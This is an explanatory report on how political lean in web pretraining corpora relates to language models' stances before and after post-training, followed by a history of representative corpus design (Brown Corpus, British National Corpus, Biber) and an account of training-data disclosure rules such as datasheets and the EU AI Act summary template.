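Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones at every stage. The post-training data contain less political content, but that content leans further left. RefinedWeb and The Pile, which other teams filtered differently, had left-to-right ratios of 2.3 and 2.6. Filters that greatly change which dialects and occupations appear in a corpus therefore don't seem to reverse its political lean.

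For OLMo 2, the researchers used Llama 3.1 70B as the classifier. They tested it on 4,434 articles from the 94 most visited US news sites, and it agreed with human labels on 75% of them. It wrongly gave a political label to 20% of the neutral articles. It must make this mistake much less often on ordinary web pages, because it labelled under 6% of Dolma as political. But even if it mislabelled only 2% of neutral pages, those pages would make up a third of the documents it labelled left or right.

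The 2026 classifier, which combines two newer models, correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning news articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so it may understate the leftward lean. The change of classifier could also explain part of the difference between OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.

The researchers also did a count without a classifier, using documents from news outlets whose political leaning they already knew. In the Dolma sample, 2,624 of these documents (84%) came from left-leaning outlets and 486 from right-leaning ones.

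Left-leaning and right-leaning documents also differ in subject. Both cover the federal government, climate and China, but left-leaning documents deal more with minority rights, affordable housing and renewable energy, and right-leaning ones with taxation, Christianity and gun laws. A base model may therefore learn left-leaning language on one subject and right-leaning language on another.

### What to compare the corpus with

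Whether 84% is a skew depends on the mix of outlets the researchers counted. Their figures imply that about 79% of the left- and right-leaning outlets on their list lean left, so a corpus that drew equally on every outlet would also contain mostly left-leaning news. After weighting for this, the researchers put the left's share at 59% in Dolma, 62% in RefinedWeb and 65% in Dolmino.

A share of 79% means about 3.7 left-leaning outlets for each right-leaning one. For Dolma, the calculation is then

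$$\frac{2624/486}{3.7}\approx 1.46, \qquad \frac{1.46}{1+1.46}\approx 59\%$$

On average, a left-leaning outlet supplied about one and a half times as many documents as a right-leaning one. This average counts every outlet equally, whatever its size. Weighting by readership or by voters' preferences would give different figures, and each could be right for some purpose.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, avoid the term "political bias" because bias means a deviation from some true or neutral value, and they argue that political neutrality is not defined well enough to measure a deviation from it. They compare models with groups of people instead, and the result depends on the group. Compared with American voters, every model they tested fell on the Democratic side. But most models agreed about equally often with Democratic and Republican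 appointees to the Supreme Court, partly because the court decides so many cases unanimously.

The same difficulty affects measurements of policy positions. Ceron and colleagues had a language model label documents as supporting or opposing a position in each of eight policy areas. The stance scores below use their counts of support and opposition in place of agreement and disagreement.

| Policy area | Dolma | OLMo 2's worked examples |
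|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Civil rights and gender equality | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| More social welfare | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| International cooperation | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Law and order | −0.15 | −0.39 |
| Restricting migration | −0.17 | −0.67 |
| Free-market economics | −0.52 | −0.42 |
| Restraint in public spending | −0.56 | −0.53 |

All eight scores point in the direction the researchers class as left, although some in the last column are based on fewer than 200 documents. A score of zero would mean that equal numbers of documents support and oppose public healthcare and pensions, but a society may not be divided that evenly. If three-quarters of a population favoured more social welfare, a corpus that exactly matched their views would score 0.5, close to Dolma's 0.53. Ceron and colleagues do not argue that developers should balance the two sides.

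### Whether the model follows the corpus

The researchers gave the models their 239 voting-advice statements, each in 72 versions, and averaged the answers within the same eight areas. They then correlated each model's eight scores with the eight scores for its training text.

The political lean of OLMo 2's base model had a correlation of 0.88 with that of Dolma and 0.91 with that of Dolmino. Its post-trained versions had correlations of 0.92 or 0.93 with their own training data. Falcon 2 had a correlation of 0.82 with RefinedWeb, and Pythia had a correlation of 0.63 with The Pile, though the Pythia result was not statistically significant. The average correlation was 0.87.

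The base models' stances were weak. In the revised study, Olmo 3's base model had scores indistinguishable from zero in two of the eight areas, and Pythia, which often gave no valid answer, had such scores in four. But Olmo 3's base model leaned in the same direction as its post-trained versions.

Incoherent answers distort a correlation less than a raw score, because they shrink all eight scores in roughly the same proportion. This adds noise but otherwise leaves the correlation unchanged. The result is therefore some evidence that OLMo 2's base model had learned a political lean that a simple average of its answers would understate.

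The evidence is less precise than a figure of 0.87 suggests, because each correlation rests on only eight points. An approximate 95% interval for a correlation $r$ among $n$ points is

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh} r \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

With $r = 0.87$ and $n = 8$, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.43 to 0.98. Averaging seven such correlations adds less precision than averaging seven independent ones would, because they all use the same eight policy areas and five come from OLMo 2.

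The corpora are also very similar to one another. In the first version of the study, the stance scores of Dolma and The Pile had a correlation of 0.99. If a model's correlation with one corpus is $a$, and the correlation between the two corpora is $b$, then the model's correlation with the second corpus must lie within

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

For OLMo 2's base model, with $a = 0.88$ and $b = 0.99$, this range is 0.80 to 0.94, so the model's stances would match The Pile, which was not among its training sources, about as well as they match Dolma. OLMo 2 leans the same way politically as a great deal of online text, but the correlation cannot show which text it learned this from. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation also cannot establish a cause.

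### Experiments that change the text

To test whether training text causes a model's political lean, researchers have to change the text and keep everything else the same. In an early experiment of this kind in 2023, Feng and colleagues continued pretraining language models on partisan text. According to Bladon and Bent, the experiment found that the slant of a corpus predicts how a model behaves on contested topics. Waight and colleagues' experiment with Chinese state media is more recent and has better controls.

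*Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) describes a simpler comparison by Yang and Roberts (2021). They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the words near it. Embeddings trained on Baidu Baike, a heavily censored Chinese encyclopedia, had more negative associations with democracy, elections and collective action than embeddings trained on Chinese Wikipedia. Word embeddings involve no post-training, so the difference must come from the text.

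These studies show that text can cause a lean, but the amount of text from each side poorly predicts a finished assistant's lean. *Whose Side Are You On?* tested nine models on 4,600 social media posts by politicians from 23 countries. Most of the models tended to support posts from Ukrainian political groups and oppose those from Russia's ruling party. Yet FineWeb contains about fifty times as many English articles from government-controlled outlets in Russia as from those in Ukraine.

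One reason may be that fewer of the Russian articles are about the war. Li and colleagues found that Russia's English-language state media cover international affairs broadly, while their Ukrainian counterparts focus on Ukraine. Post-training may also affect the answers.

### Leans that appear after pretraining

Other studies find little political lean in base models but a strong lean after post-training. Aldahoul and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B on policy questions from the 2022 and 2024 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 American voters in each year. They asked each question five times for each ordering of the answer options and took the most common answer. They then placed the models on the scale that best separates voters by their answers. On the 2022 scale, strong Democrats average −3.1 and strong Republicans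 about +4.2.

The base models mostly scored within about a point of voters who lean towards neither party. The exception was Llama, which scored −1.7 on the 2022 questions, between weak and strong Democrats. After post-training, all three models scored about −2.75 on those questions, close to strong Democrats. Qwen moved 3.4 points left, Falcon 2.9 and Llama 1.0. The 2024 questions gave a similar result.

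The researchers dropped a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always chose the first option. The other base models gave the same answer in both orders at least 85% of the time, so a preference for one position does not fully explain their near-central scores. However, this check would not catch a model that answered "support" to every question, which would also score near the centre if the survey had similar numbers of liberal and conservative proposals.

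Aldahoul and colleagues also report that the base models were at least as ideologically inconsistent as the median voter, and that post-training made them more coherent. They coded conservative answers as +1 and liberal ones as −1 and measured inconsistency by the variance. If the average of these $n$ answers is $m$, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-m)^2 = 1-m^2$$

By this measure, a model is always most inconsistent when its answers are evenly split, and it becomes more consistent as they move away from an even split. The measure can't show whether a base model holds a mixture of definite positions or answers at random.

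Rozado's tests found a difference in the same direction, as did a later study by Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), *Only a Little to the Left*. They collected 88,110 answers from eleven models to 89 statements from the World Values Survey and the Political Compass. They put each statement to the models in 30 ways, including versions rewritten to express the opposite view, and usually let the models answer in free text. The post-trained models generally leaned further left than the base models, but the measurements often changed with the prompt.

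Bladon and Bent found that post-training moved models in different directions on conflicts between countries. All three Western companies' models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese companies' models became more favourable, the exception being 01.AI's Yi. Six of the seven shifts matched the developer's country, but if the direction of each shift were random, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight.

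Two of the six are also uncertain. GLM 4 moved towards China only because its supposed base model, which may already have been trained on instruction data, started far on the other side. Mistral's base model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.04%, so its starting lean is uncertain. Mistral's post-trained version had no single lean either, disfavouring France at odds of about 4 to 1 in English but favouring it at about 1.6 to 1 in French.

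Bladon and Bent restricted their main analysis to the 31 of 79 scenarios in which models usually named a different country when asked who had acted less justifiably instead of more. This is a sensible test of whether answers depend on the content. But a scenario passed if the answer changed in 70% of the combinations of model and language, and half of those combinations involved post-trained models, so a scenario could pass even if the base models failed in 12 of their 21 combinations.

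Developers can also introduce a political lean without training on political material. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) studies reward models, which score an assistant's answers during post-training. The researchers trained some reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones and removed explicitly political material from the data, but these models still tended to prefer left-leaning statements. Differences in style between the true and false statements did not explain most of this preference. The reward models started from pretrained language models, so the preference may depend on associations they had already learned in pretraining.

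### Cultural values

Post-training does not always move models' cultural values in the same direction either. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested whether models favour a culture's norms or an individual's preferences when the two conflict. Post-training moved Llama clearly and Qwen slightly towards individual preferences, but it moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards cultural norms. Developers may encourage models to favour individual preferences by rewarding helpfulness to the user, or cultural norms by rewarding respectful answers.

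*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of five GPT models with national surveys. Responses from all five reflected values close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, even when the prompt named another culture. The large share of English in web corpora could explain this, but so could post-training by an American company, and comparing finished assistants cannot separate the two explanations.

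### Letting the model finish the sentence

A forced choice between "support" and "oppose" does not allow a balanced answer. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) instead had the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B complete 84 sentences, with openings such as "Medicare for All would". The base model usually completed political sentences with a partisan view, but not always from the same side. It called access to abortion a right and Medicare for All a disaster. When the sentence began with the name of a conservative think tank, it wrote in that organisation's voice. The post-trained model described the issue or listed arguments on both sides.

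The base model's continuations might average out near the political centre, although many of them are one-sided, as we would expect from a model that has learned to continue many kinds of political writing. A base model could therefore look balanced in a survey and still give a user a strongly partisan paragraph.

Tam also compared the two models' internal states as they processed the text. Tam had earlier used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the post-trained model's internal states that separates Republican from Democratic text. Along this direction, the base model's scores for the 84 prompts ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, while the post-trained model's ranged only from −0.01 to 0.39.

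To test whether such directions affect the output, Tam added numbers to the models' internal states as they generated text. Pushing the base model along a direction associated with attacks on Joe Biden made it produce text calling federal diversity programmes "a joke". The same change left the post-trained model's description balanced. In the earlier work, however, pushing the post-trained model along the overall partisan direction did produce partisan text. Tam concludes that post-training disconnects much of the model's partisan knowledge from its normal output without deleting it.

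The conclusion applies to one small model. Tam found the partisan direction in the post-trained version, so the base model's scores along it may not have the same political meaning. But the continuations are easier to interpret, and they show that post-training can make a model's writing more even-handed.

### Fitting the results together

Ceron and colleagues find the lean already present in base models, while Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces or greatly amplifies it. They disagree partly because they measure different things. Suppose a base model scores 0.10, 0.05 and −0.10 in three policy areas, and its post-trained version scores 0.80, 0.40 and −0.80. Both conclusions would be correct in this case, because the two sets of scores have a correlation of 1 even though post-training made every score eight times as large.

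The format of the question explains another part. Tam suggests that a post-trained model may choose the liberal option when it has to pick one, and describe both sides when it doesn't. This would explain why Llama 3.1 8B wrote balanced paragraphs while the 70B version gave near-Democratic survey answers. It also means neither result describes how the model behaves in general.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, offer a way to tell lasting preferences from effects of wording. They asked Olmo 3 7B to make 4,442 trivial choices, such as naming a random butterfly, and then put each choice in 30 everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They counted a preference as deep if the model strongly favoured one answer and kept favouring it in the new situations, and as shallow if it did not.

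| Stage of Olmo 3 7B | Deep preferences | Shallow preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After worked examples | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all post-training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Post-training added many preferences that depended on the wording but few that survived a change of situation. After the model had learned from worked examples, its deepest preferences matched the base model's favourite answer 62% of the time, compared with 21% for its shallowest. If political preferences behave like this, polling the model with only one wording would exaggerate how much post-training had changed it. They may not, because companies have reasons to train a model's political answers but little reason to train its preferences about subjects like butterflies.

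None of this shows whether post-training creates a lean or only brings out one that the base model had already learned. Models from Chinese companies tend to give answers that favour China, but those companies' corpora may also contain more Chinese text, so post-training may not be the cause.

Researchers could separate the effects of the corpus and post-training by taking two base models that differ only in their corpus and giving each the same two kinds of post-training. The corpus would be responsible if the lean varied with it under both kinds of post-training, and post-training would be responsible if the lean varied with it whatever the corpus. Waight and colleagues varied the text but kept the post-training the same. Aldahoul and colleagues and Bladon and Bent compared models before and after post-training, which shows when a lean becomes measurable but not where it came from.

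### Which base model to use as the baseline

All these comparisons need a version of the model from before post-training. But Ceron and colleagues list FLAN, a collection of instruction data, among OLMo 2's pretraining sources, so OLMo 2, like Olmo 3, had started learning to answer questions before post-training officially began. This may be one reason the two base models' political stances could be measured at all.

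Late pretraining can also change the political mix of the data. In OLMo 2's data, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents rose from 2.8 in the main stage to 3.1 in the late stage. In Olmo 3's data, the share of documents from news outlets with a known lean fell from 1.3% to 0.1%, but the share of all documents with a political lean fell only from 6.0% to 4.9%, so most of the political text in the late stage must come from sources other than those outlets. Researchers will attribute the late stage's effects to later training if their baseline is the model from before that stage, and to pretraining if it is the released base model.

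Even a base model may reflect post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) notes that Alibaba used post-trained Qwen 2 models to filter and balance the pretraining data for Qwen 2.5, and to write some of it. The paper suggests that this may contribute to the Qwen 2.5 base model's unusual behaviour in its tests, though this could not be checked. Qwen 2.5 is also the clearest case in Bladon and Bent's study and one of the three models that Aldahoul and colleagues compared. Its base model's near-neutral answers may partly reflect the post-training of the Qwen 2 models that helped prepare its data.

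## The British National Corpus: how linguists tried to build a representative sample

Whether a corpus leans left, or is skewed in any other way, depends on what one compares it with. Linguists faced this problem long before anyone trained a language model on the web. They wanted to study English in general from a collection small enough for the computers of the time, so they had to decide how much of each kind of text it should contain.

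### The Brown Corpus

*Brown Corpus Manual* (Francis and Kucera, 1964) describes an early attempt at a representative corpus. The Brown Corpus contains about a million words of American prose printed in 1961, in 500 samples of roughly 2,000 words each. Of these samples, 374 are informative prose, including 80 of academic writing, 44 of news reporting and 17 on religion. The other 126 are fiction and humour, including six of science fiction.

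These numbers came from a conference at Brown University in February 1963. The six participants drew up the categories, and each suggested how many samples every category should have. Francis and Kucera averaged the answers and later made a few changes. They then used tables of random numbers to choose the publications and the page on which each sample began. In most categories they drew from two libraries in Providence, but for some magazines they used a large second-hand shop in New York.

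The detective novels in the corpus were therefore chosen at random, but the number of detective fiction samples, 24, came from averaging several opinions. Francis and Kucera also left out verse, drama and any fiction that was more than half dialogue. They chose samples to be representative, not excellent, and warned that the word "standard" in the corpus's full name did not mean standard English. OpenAI did roughly the opposite when it used Wikipedia and books as examples of good writing for GPT-3's filter.

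### The quotas of the British National Corpus

The British National Corpus (BNC), completed in 1994, is about a hundred times larger. It has 4,049 texts and just under 100 million words of British English, mostly from 1985 to 1993. Its designers published their targets so that other researchers could review or adapt them, and the *BNC User Reference Guide* gives their reasons.

| Choice | Target | Result, by words | Stated reason |
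|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | About 10% of the corpus | 10.6% | More would be better, but recording and transcribing speech is expensive |
| Imaginative writing | 25% of the written part | 18.8% | Literature has an influential role in culture |
| Medium | 60% books, 30% periodicals, 10% other | 57%, 33%, 10% | A broad range of styles lets researchers compare them |
| Date | Informative texts from 1975, imaginative ones from 1960 | 92% of the corpus from 1985–1993 | Imaginative works have a longer shelf life |

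The designers knew that imaginative writing made up much less than a quarter of British publishers' output, and they deliberately raised its share. They divided informative writing into eight subject domains, such as applied science, world affairs and leisure. They agreed on each domain's share among themselves, only loosely following the pattern of British book publishing over the previous 20 years.

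Each genre's share of the British National Corpus depends on what one counts. Imaginative writing makes up 15% of the written texts, 19% of the words and 27% of the sentences, because its samples are longer and its sentences shorter than average. Developers of pretraining corpora have a similar choice between counting documents and counting tokens.

The designers chose about half the books at random from *Whitaker's Books in Print* for 1992, partly to check the categories they used for the other half. These books had to have a British publisher and cost less than a set price. The designers filled the quotas for the other half using bestseller lists, literary prizes, library loans and university reading collections, taking no more than 120,000 words from any one author. Some copyright owners refused permission or never replied, so the designers had to replace or drop their texts.

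Speech was harder to sample because nobody has a list of all conversations. The British National Corpus team recruited 124 adults across the United Kingdom, aiming for equal numbers of men and women, and equal numbers from each age group and each of four social classes. Each recruit carried a tape recorder for two to seven days. They told the other speakers about the recording, usually afterwards, and erased the recording if anyone objected. Together with recordings by teenagers from a related project, this produced 4.2 million words of conversation.

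Recruits from the highest of the four social classes supplied 32% of these words, and those from the lowest supplied only 15%. The designers accepted that a thousand recruits would have been better, but that would have meant transcribing 50 to 100 million words of speech, as much as the written part of the corpus.

A second spoken part contains 6.2 million words from lectures, business meetings, sermons, court hearings, sports commentary and similar events. Few people produce this kind of speech, so a sample of ordinary people's conversations would have missed most of it.

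### Text as written and text as read

A private letter usually has one writer and one reader, while a tabloid article may have one writer and millions of readers. The two texts should count equally in a corpus meant to represent the English people produce, but the article should count millions of times as much in one meant to represent the English people receive.

The teaching unit *Corpus representativeness and balance* reprints part of a 1992 paper by Atkins, Clear and Ostler on whether to sample the language people receive or the language they produce. They point out that counting by reception gives enormous weight to a tiny number of writers, and that most linguists would not accept tabloid English as a sample of how any individual reader writes or speaks. But they considered it impossible to collect a representative sample of everything people produce, so they recommended taking both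 reception and production into account.

The BNC's designers noted that published text represents what people read much better than it represents what they write, and that it is easier to obtain. But they did not select books in proportion to sales, because a few bestsellers would have crowded out most other kinds of writing. They preferred a widely read book only when they needed one on a particular subject.

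A web corpus follows neither principle, because it ignores how many readers a page has and contains almost none of people's letters, messages and conversations. Kilgarriff and Grefenstette (2003), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Web as Corpus*, also asked whether each version of a Reuters story that newspapers adapt and republish is a new piece of writing. The FineWeb and K2 teams later had to answer the same question when they decided how many copies to keep.

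### Biber's case against proportional samples

In *Representativeness in Corpus Design* (1993), the linguist Douglas Biber argued that a representative corpus should not contain each kind of language in proportion to its use. He estimated that if researchers sampled people and recorded all the language they produced, roughly 90% of the corpus would be conversation and 3% letters and notes. The remaining 7% would have to cover everything else, including newspapers, magazines, fiction, academic prose, lectures and broadcasts.

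Such a corpus would give accurate averages for the language as a whole. The average frequency of a word is

$$f=\sum_r w_r f_r$$

where $w_r$ is the share of the corpus that belongs to text type $r$ and $f_r$ is the word's frequency in that type. Suppose "you" occurs 30 times per thousand words in conversation and 5 times elsewhere. A corpus that is 90% conversation gives an average of 27.5, while one with the BNC's 4.3% gives about 6.1. Biber thought linguists seldom needed this average. They usually want to know how conversation differs from, say, academic prose, and for that they need enough of each.

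Biber therefore defined representativeness as how fully a sample covers the range of variation in a population. In the part that *Corpus representativeness and balance* reprints, Biber recommends dividing the population into text types first and sampling at random within each, as Francis and Kucera did. This guarantees that the sample includes every type on the list. A simple random sample of 500 texts has a 61% chance of missing a type that makes up one in a thousand texts ($0.999^{500}\approx 0.61$).

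Biber's approach became influential. Brezina, Hawtin and McEnery followed it when they designed an updated version of the BNC's written part, described in *The Written British National Corpus 2014* (2021). For example, they made travel blogs a separate category so that the sample would not miss them by chance. They acknowledge that the approach is disputed and cite a paper by Váradi that argues against it.

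The approach still requires somebody to list the types. Mark Davies, who built the Corpus of Contemporary American English, raises this difficulty in a review called *Designing and Evaluating Language Corpora* (2023). Some linguists would insist that a general corpus include poetry, but most people read far more words on motorway billboards in a month than in poems. Biber's principle does not determine which of these deserves a category, or how finely to divide existing categories.

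### Representative of what, and for what

Later linguists have mostly made more limited claims. Kilgarriff, Atkins and Rundell (2007), in *BNC Design Model Past its Sell-By*, describe the BNC's proportions as reasonable but say they "were not and could not have been objective". A committee of publishers and academics had chosen them, partly by how much each kind of text cost to collect. The criticism carries some weight because Atkins had helped lead the BNC project.

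Egbert, Biber and Gray argue in *Corpus Representativeness* (2022) that nobody can judge whether a corpus is representative without a specific research goal. Researchers must specify both the kind of language they are studying and the feature that interests them, such as how often academic writers use the passive. A corpus can then be representative to some degree, in some respects and for some purposes. A few hundred newspaper articles might be enough to measure how often journalists write "the" but too few to study rare idioms.

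Another chapter of their book, *Corpus Design and Representativeness in Practice* (2022), turns this into a procedure. The researcher describes the full domain and the part of it that is practical to sample, then compares that part with the full domain, and the corpus with that part. For the Brown Corpus, the full domain was all American prose printed in 1961, and the part available to sample was mostly what two libraries in Providence held. Biber considered this list less representative than the national bibliography used for a British corpus modelled on Brown, but it was at least a definite list.

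Davies also disputes the book's claim that none of the 30 corpora it surveyed had ever been tested empirically for representativeness. In Davies's view, a corpus passes such a test whenever its results agree with those from other corpora and other methods. If words known to be typical of Ireland are more common in the Irish part of a corpus, that is evidence about its quality, whether or not the official documentation mentions it. Davies was defending the corpora that the book criticised, but the point is reasonable. However, agreement between corpora would not reveal an omission they all share, such as private conversation.

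### What Common Crawl is a sample of

The same procedure is hard to apply to Common Crawl because it starts by defining the full domain, which could be the public web, everything people write or everything they read. Each choice leads to a different verdict on how representative the archive is. In practice, the archive samples pages that its crawler could reach, on domains that enough other sites link to and whose owners did not refuse, which is not a population anyone would have set out to sample.

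Kilgarriff and Grefenstette concluded in 2003 that the web "is not representative of anything else", but that other corpora weren't representative in any well-understood sense either. They still thought the web was extremely useful, but warned that one can be confident in a language model's predictions only for text of the same type as its training data. Researchers had no good theory of text types for describing what the web contains.

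*Data collection regimes* uses the linguists' term "monitor corpus" for a collection that keeps growing while its mix changes, and gives the Bank of English as the best-known example. Common Crawl resembles a monitor corpus, so a developer who trains on "the web" in two different years may be using two different mixtures.

The BNC had the opposite weakness because its design was fixed. It was carefully balanced for 1990 but gradually became a poor sample of current English. Davies points out that its written part had no web text until the 2021 update, by which time the web had been a large part of people's reading for over 20 years.

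### How developers set the shares today

Developers who combine several sources still have to decide what share of the data each one supplies, as the BNC's committee did. OpenAI used its judgement to set the shares for GPT-3, and the Olmo 3 team used benchmark scores.

Other methods learn each source's share during training. DoReMi, which researchers at Google and Stanford published in 2023, trains a small model and keeps raising the weight of whichever sources that model predicts much worse than a reference model does. The developer then uses the average weights to train a large model. This needs no benchmark, but someone still has to divide the text into sources and choose the mixture for the reference model. The method is designed to avoid poor performance on any source, which is closer to Biber's goal of coverage than to proportional sampling.

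In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) show how choosing text by benchmark changes the balance between kinds of text. They used an English web corpus that a classifier had sorted by register, the linguists' term for a kind of text defined by the situation in which it is used, such as a recipe or a news report. Some documents have more than one label, so the amounts of text counted for each register overlap.

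| Register | Tokens, in billions |
|---|---|
| Wikis and information sites | 695 |
| News, blogs and other narrative | 545 |
| Discussion forums | 314 |
| Interviews and speeches | 32 |
| Song lyrics and poems | 20 |

Interviews and speeches make up only about 1% of the labelled text, compared with 10.6% for speech in the BNC, and there is almost no ordinary conversation. The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of each register and averaged their scores on nine benchmarks. Descriptive and instructional text produced the best scores, opinion did surprisingly well and news did poorly. A model trained on the corpus's natural mixture beat every model trained on a single register.

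Some combinations of the better registers scored very well, but adding forum discussions or spoken text lowered their scores. A developer who follows these tests would cut back further on the text that most resembles conversation, and Biber thought conversation made up most of the language people produce. Myntti and colleagues note that none of their benchmarks tests poetry and that a low score does not make a register worthless.

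The Apertus team emphasised coverage more. Besides honouring opt-outs, it trained on text in more than 1,800 languages and gave about 40% of the tokens to languages other than English. This resembles Biber's approach, since a random sample of a few languages would have left out most of the small ones. Non-English languages still make up a smaller share than in Common Crawl, where they account for about 58% of pages, although pages and tokens are different measures.

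### At trillions of words

One of Biber's reasons for quotas does not apply to a very large corpus. A text type that makes up one in a thousand documents would almost certainly appear millions of times among the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's final mix. But even a larger crawl would still miss text that no crawler can reach.

The BNC's method of collecting conversation would also be impractical at this scale. It produced about 28,000 words per person, so a trillion words would require around 36 million people with recorders. In 2007, Kilgarriff and colleagues already expected automatic transcription to change corpus design. It has made speech much cheaper to process, but asking every speaker for permission has not become much easier.

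A more basic difference is that linguists can keep the parts of a corpus separate, whereas a base model learns from all of them together. Someone studying fiction in the BNC can ignore the quota for fiction. A base model uses the shares whenever it has to guess what kind of text it is continuing. By Bayes' rule, if it has learned its corpus well, the probability that it assigns to type $r$ is

$$P(r\mid\text{prompt})\propto w_r\,P(\text{prompt}\mid r)$$

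Suppose 90% of a corpus is conversation and 10% is official reports. If a prompt is equally likely in both, the model continues it as conversation at odds of 9 to 1. If the prompt is 100 times as likely in a report, the model continues it as a report at odds of about 11 to 1. The shares therefore matter little when the prompt makes the kind of text obvious, but they matter a great deal when a user asks a question about taxation without context, since many kinds of writers, with different opinions, might have asked it.

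Biber's solution therefore only partly helps developers. Covering many types of text gives a model a wide range, but it does not determine what the model should do by default. A developer needs the proportions of each type to settle that, but Biber set proportions aside, and the BNC's designers could not find objective ones even for a single country's books.

It is hard to know who wrote the text even in a small corpus. The British National Corpus does not record the author's age for 75% of its written words, or the author's sex for 41%. Developers cannot expect to do better with billions of anonymous pages, so any claim that a web corpus represents a population's writers is largely a guess.

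The BNC's compilers chose half of its books at random, and a model developer could copy that method more easily. A developer could publish a random sample of the crawl, taken before filtering and labelled with the same categories as the final corpus. Comparing the two would show how much of each kind of text the developer had added or removed.

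## Disclosure of training data: datasheets, the EU template and California's law

The designers of the British National Corpus could not find objective proportions for British English, so they published the ones they had chosen and explained why. Supporters of disclosure want AI developers to do much the same with training data by describing what they collected, what they removed and why. Other people can then judge whether the data suits their purpose, without having to agree on what a neutral corpus would contain.

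In 2018, researchers made detailed proposals for disclosing training data. The European Union and California have since made some disclosure compulsory, but neither requires as much detail about filtering as the researchers wanted.

### Questions for people who build datasets

In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) proposed that language datasets come with a data statement, because they were concerned about developers who use language from one population to build technology for another. In the statement, compilers first explain which texts they included and why, "both in the original collection and in any further sub-selection" (quoted in Wenink, *Data Statements for NLP*). They also describe the variety of language and the speakers' age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social position. *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets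 with Data Statements* (McMillan-Major and Bender, 2024) gives preprocessing and limitations their own headings.

The developer of a web corpus can answer the question about selection, because it selected the text itself, but not the questions about speakers.

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) modelled their datasheets on those used in electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing how it performs and what it is good for. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), their version has over fifty questions, on subjects from a dataset's purpose and funding to its preprocessing and maintenance. One question, listed in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), is whether the dataset contains all possible instances or only a sample of a larger set. Common Crawl is a sample, but nobody has fully defined the larger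 set it comes from.

Both kinds of document are voluntary and take a lot of work. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* includes datasheets for three popular datasets and introduces a shorter format because full datasheets were not feasible for many more.

Researchers can also examine a corpus directly. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) introduced tools for counting and searching text in very large collections. Researchers can use them to check a developer's description of a corpus against the text and to compare several corpora using the same measurements. But the tools require access to the corpus, which most large companies keep private, and they show only the text that survived filtering.

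### The EU's form

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including open ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The summary must follow the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers every stage from pretraining to post-training.

In the first part, the provider identifies itself, the model and any earlier model it modified. It also describes the languages and types of content, and gives the latest date of collection. It ticks one of three ranges for the amount of text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The second part covers the sources.

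| Source | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets, including Common Crawl | Name and link for each large dataset, and a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has any, and whether this is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Pages from the provider's own crawler | The crawler's name, purpose and behaviour, the dates, the types of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
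| User data | Whether it used any, and from which products |
| AI-generated data | Which models produced it |
| Other sources, such as books it scanned | A description |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same kind that the provider used, so a provider can have at most 33 large text datasets to list. Small companies need to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

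The list of domains covers only pages that the provider crawled itself or had somebody crawl for it, so a provider that takes all its web text from Common Crawl can name the archive and list no websites.

In the third part, the provider describes how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content, for example with word lists or classifiers. The Commission specifies that measures against illegal content do not include "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model".

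To protect trade secrets, the Commission left out the exact mix of sources and exactly how providers curate their data. These choices produce the pretraining distribution. The Commission also hopes the summaries will help companies that build on a model to assess the diversity of its data, but a company can learn from the form only that the training text includes Arabic, not whether Arabic makes up 5% of the text or 0.05%.

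Providers also don't have to report AI models they used only to clean or enrich data, so the form would probably not reveal a choice like the FineWeb-Edu team's use of Llama 3 to grade web pages.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

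Most large companies waited until enforcement was close. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found four summaries in January, none from a leading developer, and a similar document from Microsoft. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the count for early August. By December, the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries. It also listed 46 models, including several of Google's Gemini models, that the lab believes need a summary but for which it could not find one.

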